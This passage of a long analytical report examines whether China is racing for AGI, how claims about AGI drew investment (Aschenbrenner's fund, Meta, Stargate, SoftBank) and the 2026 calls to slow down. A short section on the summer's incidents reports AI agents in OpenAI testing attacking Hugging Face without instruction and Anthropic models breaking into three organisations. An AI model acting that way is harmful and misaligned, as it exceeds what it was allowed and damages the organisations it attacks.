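### What the companies want and who pays

Chinese executives make claims about AGI as bold as those of American executives. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI "a certainty" and said that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu, like Altman, had a commercial reason to predict a future that would need a lot of it. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said he wants to build AGI, and so has Zhipu's chief executive.

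Chinese AI companies have had much less money to spend than American ones. Transformer reports that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the difference between the two countries, because Zhipu is a start-up, while Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. DeepSeek, which grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, didn't initially depend on outside investors either.

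Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, however, sees a similar difference across the industry. He says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. He attributes the difference partly to government policy and partly to limits on what the companies can do. A laboratory that can't buy the best chips might want AGI as much as OpenAI does, so its low spending is weak evidence that it is less ambitious.

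Government support encourages companies to sell useful products that run on Chinese chips. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale School of Management, told DigiChina that the finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because, in practice, it couldn't win large public contracts otherwise. Sun concludes that the state rewards companies for following its priorities but doesn't tell them which models to build.

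A national AGI project would also need large amounts of centrally controlled computing power, and Transformer found no concerted move to create that. The government is building a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says it is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. That is useful for many separate jobs, but training a leading model usually takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips.

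Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Asia Society, notes that the Five-Year Plan also provides for exploring very large computing clusters. If Beijing built one and reserved it for a single laboratory's attempt at AGI, that would be much better evidence of a race than Wu's speech.

### A small gap does not prove a race

Chinese models have come much closer to American ones since Leopold Aschenbrenner ranked them in the second tier in 2024, and Gilad Abiri puts the remaining performance gap at 2%. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models, which anyone can download, catch up with the frontier within months. Späth was writing about open models in general, but Chinese companies make many of the best ones.

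Test scores don't measure how many months one company is behind another. If two models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores will be close even if one company is a year behind on harder work. A gap measured in months can also mislead, because outsiders usually see only the models that companies have released.

Neither measure shows what Chinese laboratories are trying to do. A company that copied each American advance six months later would look close to its American rivals in every comparison, even if it had never tried to get ahead. Chorzempa says observers often describe Chinese laboratories as "fast followers" of this kind.

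Following the leader is a sensible strategy if the company in second place can still make money, but a poor one if the first to reach AGI can dominate everyone else. Chinese laboratories may therefore not believe in a winner-takes-all prize, or they may believe in it but be unable to go faster without more chips. The size of the gap is consistent with both explanations.

Späth thinks the contest between the United States and China is "first-past-the-post", because the best models, the most computing power and the most talented researchers will help decide which country dominates. If he is right, China has good reason to race. But its leaders would race for that reason only if they shared his view, and their published plans suggest they expect large benefits from AI without coming first.

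### The case that Beijing does want AGI

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI and widespread use of AI together, and rejects the idea that China cares only about practical uses. Widespread use brings growth and political support, and frontier research frees China from dependence on foreign technology.

Jamestown's evidence includes speeches by China's leader, Xi Jinping. In October 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI was a way to take the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to explore its unknown frontiers. Jamestown concedes that this speech didn't use the term AGI. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. He plainly wants China to lead, but he could mean in chips, robots and software rather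 than AGI.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is better evidence. It opened in 2020 with support from the city government and two national ministries, and its task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans. "General-purpose" is too weak a translation for that goal. In 2023 the city also promised computing power, data and research money for large models and for new paths to AGI.

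The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that making language models larger will produce AGI. He thinks an AGI must be able to act in the physical world, and so does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. China is paying for AGI research, but some of it takes a different approach from the one American companies are spending so much on. The two countries could still be racing, but only if each is hurrying because of the other, and the institute's existence doesn't show that.

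Some of Jamestown's other examples look more like regional development policy. Anhui province held a "general AI" competition with more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up there. Jamestown also says that AI+ "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But the State Council's benchmark is the spread of agents and smart devices, and counting those as AGI would make almost any policy to promote AI an AGI policy.

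China might also be hiding its aims. Rendall and colleagues say only that China doesn't obviously talk or act like a competitor for superintelligence "at any rate in public". National plans that barely mention AGI don't rule out a secret programme, which would be kept out of them anyway. But Katzke and Futerman argued that the necessary chips and electricity would be difficult to hide. The State Council also encourages companies to publish their models, which American laboratories can then learn from. That would be strange if it expected the first AGI to bring world domination. Chorzempa adds, however, that the Five-Year Plan doesn't prevent companies such as Alibaba from keeping later models private.

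China's government says openly that it wants AI for its armed forces. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems. The United States has similar aims, so a military AI race could be under way even if neither government is trying to build AGI first.

### A story that could come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that race rhetoric could intensify competition. In a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He calls it a dangerous fiction because it distorts reality and could become self-fulfilling.

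Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see less secrecy and technology control than in the nuclear arms race, and they note that even the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats. They also fear that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

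The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection published by a Cambridge University project in June, makes a similar argument. Verity Harding, who directs the project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She argues that leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race, and don't know where it ends, will refuse to slow down or to help anyone else go faster. She recommends the space race as a better model because the rivals eventually agreed on rules. Booz Allen and CSIS had used the same comparison in 2017 to alarm Washington.

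Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues in the collection that domestic pressure can lock states into a competition as much as real geopolitical need can. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, uses Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. A government that took his advice might well speed up, even if it rejected the language of an arms race.

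Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma shows how American talk of dominance could push China to race. In their game, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will do the same. Suppose China puts the chance at 20%, and American speeches about dominance lower its estimate to 5%. China should now race, although it has learned nothing new about AGI and would still prefer that both countries hold back. The example depends on Chinese leaders hearing the speeches, believing them and having no better information about American plans.

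### Did Chinese leaders respond to American talk?

There is very little direct evidence that American rhetoric about AI influenced China. The best account comes from Samm Sacks of New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published *Winning the Race*. The document's first sentence describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Transformer reports that at one meeting, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

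The remark supports part of the self-fulfilling argument, because weaker safeguards are one way to race. But it comes from one unnamed person and was relayed by an American critic of the race story. It is also about a government plan that called for dominance in AI generally, so it isn't evidence that claims about AGI had the same effect.

A month later the State Council still included safety in AI+. It called for risk assessment, monitoring and emergency response systems, and for global governance of AI through the United Nations. Officials had probably begun drafting AI+ before the American plan came out, so it is only weak evidence that the advocates of guardrails recovered.

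Transformer, Rendall and colleagues, and Jamestown do not name any Chinese official, scholar or company that cited American claims about AGI, or the 2024 US commission's proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program", as a reason to speed up. Chinese leaders debate in private, and no lawsuit has made their emails public, so the lack of named examples is weaker evidence than it would be in the United States.

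The order of events gives some further help.

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council publishes its AI plan | |
| October 2018 | Xi urges scientists to explore AI's frontiers | |
| 2020 | Beijing's AGI institute opens | |
| October–November 2022 | | Government restricts chip sales; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| May 2023 | City of Beijing announces support for AGI research | AI executives sign the extinction statement |
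| November 2024 | | Commission proposes a national AGI programme |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | |
| April 2025 | Xi tells the Politburo to "win the advantage" | |
| July–August 2025 | State Council issues AI+ | White House publishes *Winning the Race* |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan includes the phrase for AGI | |

Xi's first speech and the founding of the institute came years before the public American calls to beat China to AGI, so those calls can't explain them. The city of Beijing acted six months after ChatGPT's release and a week before the extinction statement, so ChatGPT is a likelier influence than the statement. Xi's 2025 speech followed the commission's proposal, but R1 came out in between, and Jamestown thinks R1 convinced Chinese leaders that AGI was within reach.

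Chorzempa finds that the Five-Year Plan resembles the American plan in its language about "fierce international competition" and its repeated calls to accelerate. The Chinese planners may have echoed Washington, but Xi was already talking about global technological competition in 2018.

### Chip controls as another cause

American export controls have affected Chinese policy more visibly than American speeches have. Triolo told DigiChina that Beijing wrote its previous five-year plan before the controls and treated chips as part of ordinary modernisation. In the new plan, it emphasises removing bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. Schaefer thinks the controls are also pushing China to use its existing chips more efficiently. Shared cloud data centres generally leave fewer chips idle, but by one measure about 28% of Chinese organisations' computing uses the cloud, compared with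 roughly 60% in the United States.

There are other possible explanations besides the controls. ChatGPT also came out between the two plans and would have raised Beijing's interest in AI anyway, and China had wanted technological self-reliance long before 2022. But chips come first among the priorities for "unconventional measures", as one would expect from a country that can no longer count on buying them.

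Talk about AGI may have affected China indirectly, through US export controls. Triolo says that fear of a Chinese AGI contributed to the October 2022 rules, which also had a military purpose. If he is right, the people who spread that fear in Washington helped drive China's effort to make its own chips.

It is also unclear whether the US chip export controls brought a Chinese AGI closer. They left Chinese laboratories with less computing power for training large models, but they also gave Beijing a stronger reason to build a chip industry that Washington could not cut off. Such an industry would make it harder for the United States to slow any later race.

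## Whether money followed the talk, 2024 to 2026

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023 and about $410 billion in 2025, much of it on AI data centres. Claims about AGI grew bolder over the same years, and critics think they helped bring in the money. Fortune (2025) wrote that investors were no longer just backing companies but betting that AGI was "right around the corner". The money may instead have come because the models kept improving and customers kept paying for them.

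### How a promise can raise money

Sociologists of technology have a theory of how promises attract investment. Harro van Lente argued in 1993 that a promise about a technology turns into a requirement once enough people accept it. In this theory, a company that has promised AGI has to hire researchers and build data centres to show progress. Its rivals then feel obliged to match it, and their spending makes the original promise more believable.

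*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this thinking to AGI. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints, from "deep hype", which lasts longer because nobody can check the promise yet. People disagree about what AGI is, what it will do and how it will make money, and the expected date keeps moving. In September 2024 Altman expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and by January 2025 he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

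The paper is theoretical and relies on what AI leaders have said, with no evidence from investors about why they invested. It also dates the 2023 pause letter to six days after Altman's first Senate hearing, when the letter came out almost two months before the hearing. Its main financial example is the funding round of up to $40 billion that SoftBank led for OpenAI in spring 2025, which it says was explicitly meant to pay for AGI research. OpenAI did announce the round as money to build towards AGI, but the same announcement mentioned the 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week, so an investor could have been paying for the prospect of AGI or for a product that was already popular.

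The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything can be used to justify any expense or harm. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about data centre emissions by arguing that people were not going to solve climate change by themselves, but AGI might. AI Now also thinks that promising AGI keeps money flowing into computing power, and it agrees that warnings of extinction work as advertising.

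AI Now cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative. Hopes of new weapons and fear of Japanese AI drove the programme, which failed by its own standards. This suggests that governments, at least, have funded promises of this kind before a product existed.

Investors have also backed talk of superintelligence with money. AI Now cites Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever helped found after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Within a year investors valued it at $30 billion, although it had no product and had said it would not sell one before it built superintelligence. Sutskever's reputation could explain the valuation, since he had led research at OpenAI, and some investors may have expected a larger company to buy the team. But this is one of the best examples of money following a claim about superintelligence.

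### Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had never worked as an investor, launched a hedge fund called Situational Awareness LP at about the same time as his 2024 essay of that name. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying on a podcast tied to the launch that if markets fully priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x".

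Goldman's interviews are unusually direct evidence that claims about AGI helped persuade investors to give Aschenbrenner money. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who put in his own money and now advises the fund, found the essay "provocative" and liked that Aschenbrenner and his research director, Carl Shulman, knew the AI industry from the inside. The manager of another hedge fund was struck by Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI would affect the economy so much that investors could fully profit from it only in the biggest, most liquid markets.

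The essay was not the only reason investors backed the fund. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe and one of the first backers, had reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021. Another backer, the investor Nat Friedman, got to know him in 2023 after reading one of his blog posts. The fund's results also impressed Duncan. When DeepSeek's R1 caused a sell-off in January 2025, Aschenbrenner and Shulman thought other investors were overreacting and bought shares.

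The fund's size is hard to establish. Large American investment managers must file a quarterly list of their holdings, called a 13F, but it leaves out private companies, borrowing and short sales. It also counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers, even though the option costs far less.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $225 million | Money raised |
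| Mid-2025 | $1.5 billion | Reported assets |
| 31 March 2026 | $13.8 billion | 13F: $3.9 billion of shares; the rest is options |
| 30 June 2026 | $20.2 billion | 13F total |
| Early July 2026 | $30–45 billion | Press reports of the fund's peak |
| After 30 July 2026 | $8–10 billion | Press reports, mostly private stakes |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.58 billion | 13F: $0.53 billion of shares; the rest is options |

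The starting figure comes from Mint's *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*, but Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the ‘Nostradamus of AI’* cites a *New York Times* figure of only $100 million. The March breakdown, from the data site Arkolith, includes $8.5 billion in put options, which pay out when shares fall, so the $13.8 billion total was not all a bet on AI.

The filings and the reported returns allow a rough estimate of how much money investors contributed. The fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025, which would have turned $225 million into about $330 million. If it really had $1.5 billion by then, more than $1 billion had probably come from new investors. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on a German investment site, gives returns of 193% for 2025 and 439% for the first half of 2026. At those rates, $1.5 billion in mid-2025 would have become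 about $16 billion a year later without any new money from investors. Aschenbrenner probably raised a billion dollars or more through his ideas and contacts, and much of the fund's remaining growth came from rising share prices.

Even that money did not all reach companies building AI. When a hedge fund buys existing shares in a memory-chip maker, the money goes to the previous owner. The chip maker benefits only indirectly, if a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. The fund's private investments, which include stakes in Anthropic and the chip start-up MatX, could have had a more direct effect.

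The fund had borrowed to hold about four dollars in shares for every dollar of its own. When AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, its lenders demanded more collateral. On 30 July the fund sold most of its listed shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, and it finished the month down 67%.

Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* lists what Aschenbrenner's hedge fund held at the end of September. Its largest shareholding was $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. The fund also held about $92 million of shares in four other companies, and options on Nebius, SanDisk, Bloom Energy and a memory-chip fund. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, but the filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned them.

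His forecasts became bolder after the losses. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter of more than 160 pages, dated 24 November, in which he predicted that most of today's companies would lose their value on the way to superintelligence. *爆仓的"AI股神"写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article for Tencent's technology news service, adds that he expected the leading AI laboratories to have combined annualised revenue above $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The fund was not accepting new money, so the letter could not have brought in new clients, though it may have helped to keep existing ones. Those clients also had a good reason to stay regardless of the forecasts, since the fund reported that it was still up 88.5% for the year to September.

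### Meta's superintelligence laboratory

Meta turned to superintelligence after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became head of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Friedman and his investing partner, Daniel Gross, joined too. Gross had been running Safe Superintelligence and, like Friedman, had backed Aschenbrenner's fund. Altman said Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Meta's technology chief accused him of exaggerating how many people had received such offers.

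On the podcast *Access* that September, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate to misspend "a couple of hundred billion dollars", but that the greater risk was building too slowly and being unprepared if superintelligence came early.

Whether this makes sense depends on how much he thinks superintelligence is worth, because a high enough value could justify spending that Meta's existing business could not. Suppose Meta would waste $200 billion if superintelligence did not come early, and sees a 10% chance that it will. The expected waste is $180 billion, so building early pays only if missing superintelligence would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion, close to what the whole company was worth at the time. If Meta could find another use for half of the spare capacity, the threshold would fall to $900 billion.

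Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and advertising was bringing in tens of billions of dollars a quarter, so he did not need to convince anybody else. His comments are strong evidence that an executive's belief in superintelligence affected spending, but they don't show that other executives' speeches gave him that belief. Llama 4's reception and his rivals' products could have been enough to convince him.

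In October he also told investors that if superintelligence took longer, Meta could use the extra computing power in its existing business. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made much the same argument in July 2024 without relying on superintelligence. He said underinvesting in AI was far riskier than overinvesting because Google could use the equipment for other things.

### Stargate and SoftBank

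In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced a target of $500 billion for Stargate over the next four years and said they would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, replied that they didn't have the money.

By May the developers of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had arranged about $15 billion, mostly in loans. This was a small fraction of the headline figure, though it understates the site's cost because it covered buildings and power but not most of the chips. In September the partners announced five more American sites and said they now had plans for more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Those plans were firmer than a target, but they don't show how much was actually spent.

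OpenAI also reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, beginning in 2027. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. The deal is a literal example of van Lente's theory because it turned OpenAI's ambition into a contract that OpenAI had to fund through sales, loans or new investors. Oracle could then borrow and build on the strength of that contract.

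SoftBank is a better test of whether talk about superintelligence came before the money. In June 2024 its founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders that he had been born to bring about artificial superintelligence, which he expected to be 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years. SoftBank first invested in OpenAI that autumn, putting in about $500 million, then led the much larger round of 2025. It sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion while raising cash, and finished paying OpenAI in December 2025. OpenAI had received this money, unlike most of the Stargate money.

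Son's belief in AGI plausibly made SoftBank invest more than a cautious investor would have. But he also put more than $10 billion into the office-rental company WeWork, whose founder made grand claims too, so without AGI he might have funded another grand idea.

When SoftBank and Microsoft put their expectations for OpenAI into contracts, they wrote about ownership and profit. SoftBank's terms, which were more down to earth than Son's speeches, let it cut the round from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. AI Now and Belsunces Gonçalves both cite reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI, for the purposes of their agreement, as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits.

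### Why the totals cannot settle it

The companies' revenue grew even faster than the spending.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies | about $150 billion | about $250 billion | about $410 billion |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue at year end | about $0.1 billion | about $1 billion | about $9 billion |

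The capital spending figures come from the companies' accounts and include leased equipment and some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The revenue figures come from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and from Dario Amodei. Annualised revenue projects a recent month or so of revenue over a full year, so for a company that is growing quickly it is higher than the revenue of the past twelve months.

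Models improved as well. METR, which tests AI models, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, according to 晓静. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI helping with the research. It used Anthropic's own data, and a letter from one of Anthropic's investors made the estimate public.

These trends are what the critics would expect if bold claims attract money for chips, which are used to build better models that customers pay for. But talk, spending and revenue would also rise together if better models led customers to pay, investors to spend and executives to make bolder predictions. In that case, spending would not change if every executive stopped mentioning AGI. Both could also be happening at once.

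Spending ahead of revenue is weak evidence that companies expect AGI. A data centre takes years to build, so they have to spend first even if they expect only more customers. The gap between the $410 billion and the roughly $29 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning shows that investors expected a lot of growth, but not that they expected AGI. That comparison also leaves out what the four companies earn from selling AI and computing power to many other businesses.

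Amazon spent the most of the four in 2025, about $130 billion, although its chief executive, Andy Jassy, talks about AGI much less than Zuckerberg or Altman does. In February 2025 he told investors that Amazon bought chips and data centres only when it saw strong signs of demand from cloud customers. Amazon has an AGI research team and owns part of Anthropic, so the idea has some influence there too. But if talk about AGI were the main cause of the spending, the biggest spender would probably talk about it more.

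Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in its first year with no revenue. That was less than 1% of what the four large companies spent in 2025. Belief in AGI seems to matter most for start-ups, a few wealthy investors and executives such as Zuckerberg and Son who can act on their own convictions. Most of the money came from companies that already had large, profitable businesses and customers for the computing power.

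### What markets did after AI news

Share prices and bond yields change within minutes of an announcement, so they can help separate the effects of different kinds of news. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) ranked listed American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by about 0.4 percentage points a day. That is a large difference, but the news was a product release rather than executives' talk about AGI.

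Bond yields can be used to test whether investors believe in AGI itself. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years, or dead, have less reason to save. Borrowers would then have to offer lenders higher interest, so long-term yields should rise when investors become more convinced that AGI is coming. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term yields on US government and corporate bonds typically fell around the major model releases of 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks.

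In their model, the fall means that investors either expected slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, including extinction and enormous abundance, had become less likely. This is evidence against the view that each new AI model convinced markets that AGI was near. But investors might have expected even better models, and there were few major releases in those two years, so unrelated economic news could have affected the result.

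Both studies measure reactions to products, so neither isolates the effect of what executives said. To do that, researchers would need speeches or interviews in which executives made a new claim about AGI on a day without a product launch, a contract or financial results. Such cases are rare, partly because executives like to make their boldest claims when they have something to announce.

Meta's share price shows how hard it is to tell whether investors are responding to executives' talk. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter saying superintelligence was "now in sight", and the shares rose 11% the next day. On 29 October he again used superintelligence to defend Meta's spending, and the shares fell 11%. Meta had also reported a 22% rise in revenue in July. In October it reported a 26% rise, but warned that costs would grow much faster in 2026 and took a tax charge of about $16 billion.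 Since Zuckerberg talked about superintelligence both times, the financial news better explains why the shares moved in opposite directions.

Oracle's shares moved further than Meta's, and they moved because of contracts. They rose 36% in one day in September 2025, after the company reported that customers had committed to $455 billion of future purchases, much of it from OpenAI. By late November the shares had lost the entire gain, as investors worried about Oracle's debts and whether OpenAI could pay.

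The falls of autumn 2026 are no easier to interpret. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* links them partly to fears of a slowdown in AI development after remarks by Amodei and Altman in September. It also mentions companies' debts, the risk that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would delay data centres, and the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

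## Warnings and calls to slow down, April to December 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all agreed publicly that AI should advance more slowly. Frank warnings like these could restrain a race by making companies more cautious and leading governments to negotiate, or feed it by convincing listeners that AI was even more powerful than they had thought and that they should hurry to get ahead. There are signs of both effects. But AI systems had also broken into real organisations that summer, and those incidents could have caused much of the caution even without the warnings.

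### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it would not offer to the public. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and an attacker could use the same skill. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and other organisations so that they could fix their software first.

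The US government took the danger seriously. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of big American banks to discuss it. In June the government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cyber defence. Anthropic may have influenced the timing of the release, but OpenAI would probably have built the model anyway. A week is too short to develop such a model, and OpenAI had already begun treating its models as a high cyber risk in February.

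80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls Mythos the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and reports that China should have an equally good model within months. That forecast is based on the usual gap between the two countries' models, about six and a half months across dozens of tests, so it isn't evidence that the announcement made any Chinese company hurry. The effect on investors is also uncertain, because withholding the model may have impressed them but also meant turning away customers.

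Anthropic itself used the growing power of AI to argue for a bigger American lead. In a 2026 paper on competition with China, it urged policymakers to tighten controls on advanced computing, stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models, and spread AI faster among democracies to give them a "commanding lead" by 2028. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treated Mythos as proof that AI models now mattered to the balance of power between countries. The Decoder saw Cold War logic in his proposal for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and shut out their adversaries. He had wanted such a coalition since 2024 and now used Mythos as a further argument for it.

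### The summer's incidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also appeared that summer. The writer Jasmine Sun dates it to the end of July in *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, although Sun places the incident shortly after the letter. METR's account of the attack's scale came out only on 26 August. Sun recalls that in mid-August, weeks after the letter appeared, the incident was not yet a big story and people were much angrier about data centres.

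Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also issued a warning. In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, echoed the claim. Hanania writes in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* that he knew something had changed when he saw Coxon interviewed on Fox and CNN.

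People had been predicting extinction for years without this effect. Sun thinks public hostility to AI companies, which had grown along with the data centres, now combined with a fear backed by a real example. Martin also points to reports of people trying to use Claude for research that could help them build biological weapons. The incidents seem to have made the warnings believable. People may also have found the incidents more alarming because they had heard the warnings, since they could otherwise have taken the Hugging Face attack for one company's security failure.

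### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

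He wanted companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make each one safe. His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult.
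- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He believed that researchers could now learn a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

But in a passage on China that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises, Amodei argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wrote that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, those projects could dominate democracies militarily.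 The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backed limits on selling China advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models.

This call for restraint contains the safer-hands argument, and as in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as putting the American lead at six to nine months. If he is right, American companies could give up nine months at most, less than the year or two Amodei wanted. Tighter chip controls could make up the difference by slowing China down, so they were essential to Amodei's plan. But they also gave Beijing a reason to reject the third step.

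Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei never explained what a lead in AI consists of. One country could have the best model while the other used AI in more factories, and drones also require minerals, engineers and supply chains. He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey China. This is a little unfair, because Amodei expected Chinese projects to risk losing control too. Bauschard's warning that Beijing could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act was running out is harder to answer, and it resembles Katzke and Futerman's argument about why a rival might attack.

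### Rivals and investors

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei and that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. The Indian Express quotes him saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the discussion there had begun before the essay. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis also expressed support.

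Musk soon qualified his agreement. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The race would then continue inside the laboratories, where outsiders would find it harder to follow.

Martin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Evaluators inside both companies could provide that assurance, and a joint slowdown might then leave both better off than racing. But the evaluators would need to know what to measure, and Nathan Lambert, another guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, argued that nobody can measure the frontier.

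Martin reports that AI shares fell in the days after the essay. If investors had treated it mainly as an advertisement for AGI, shares should have risen. The fall suggests that many expected slower progress to reduce or delay profits. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed yet, so the fall is weak evidence of what investors thought of the two companies whose leaders had spoken most clearly. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering.

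### Anthropic's share offering

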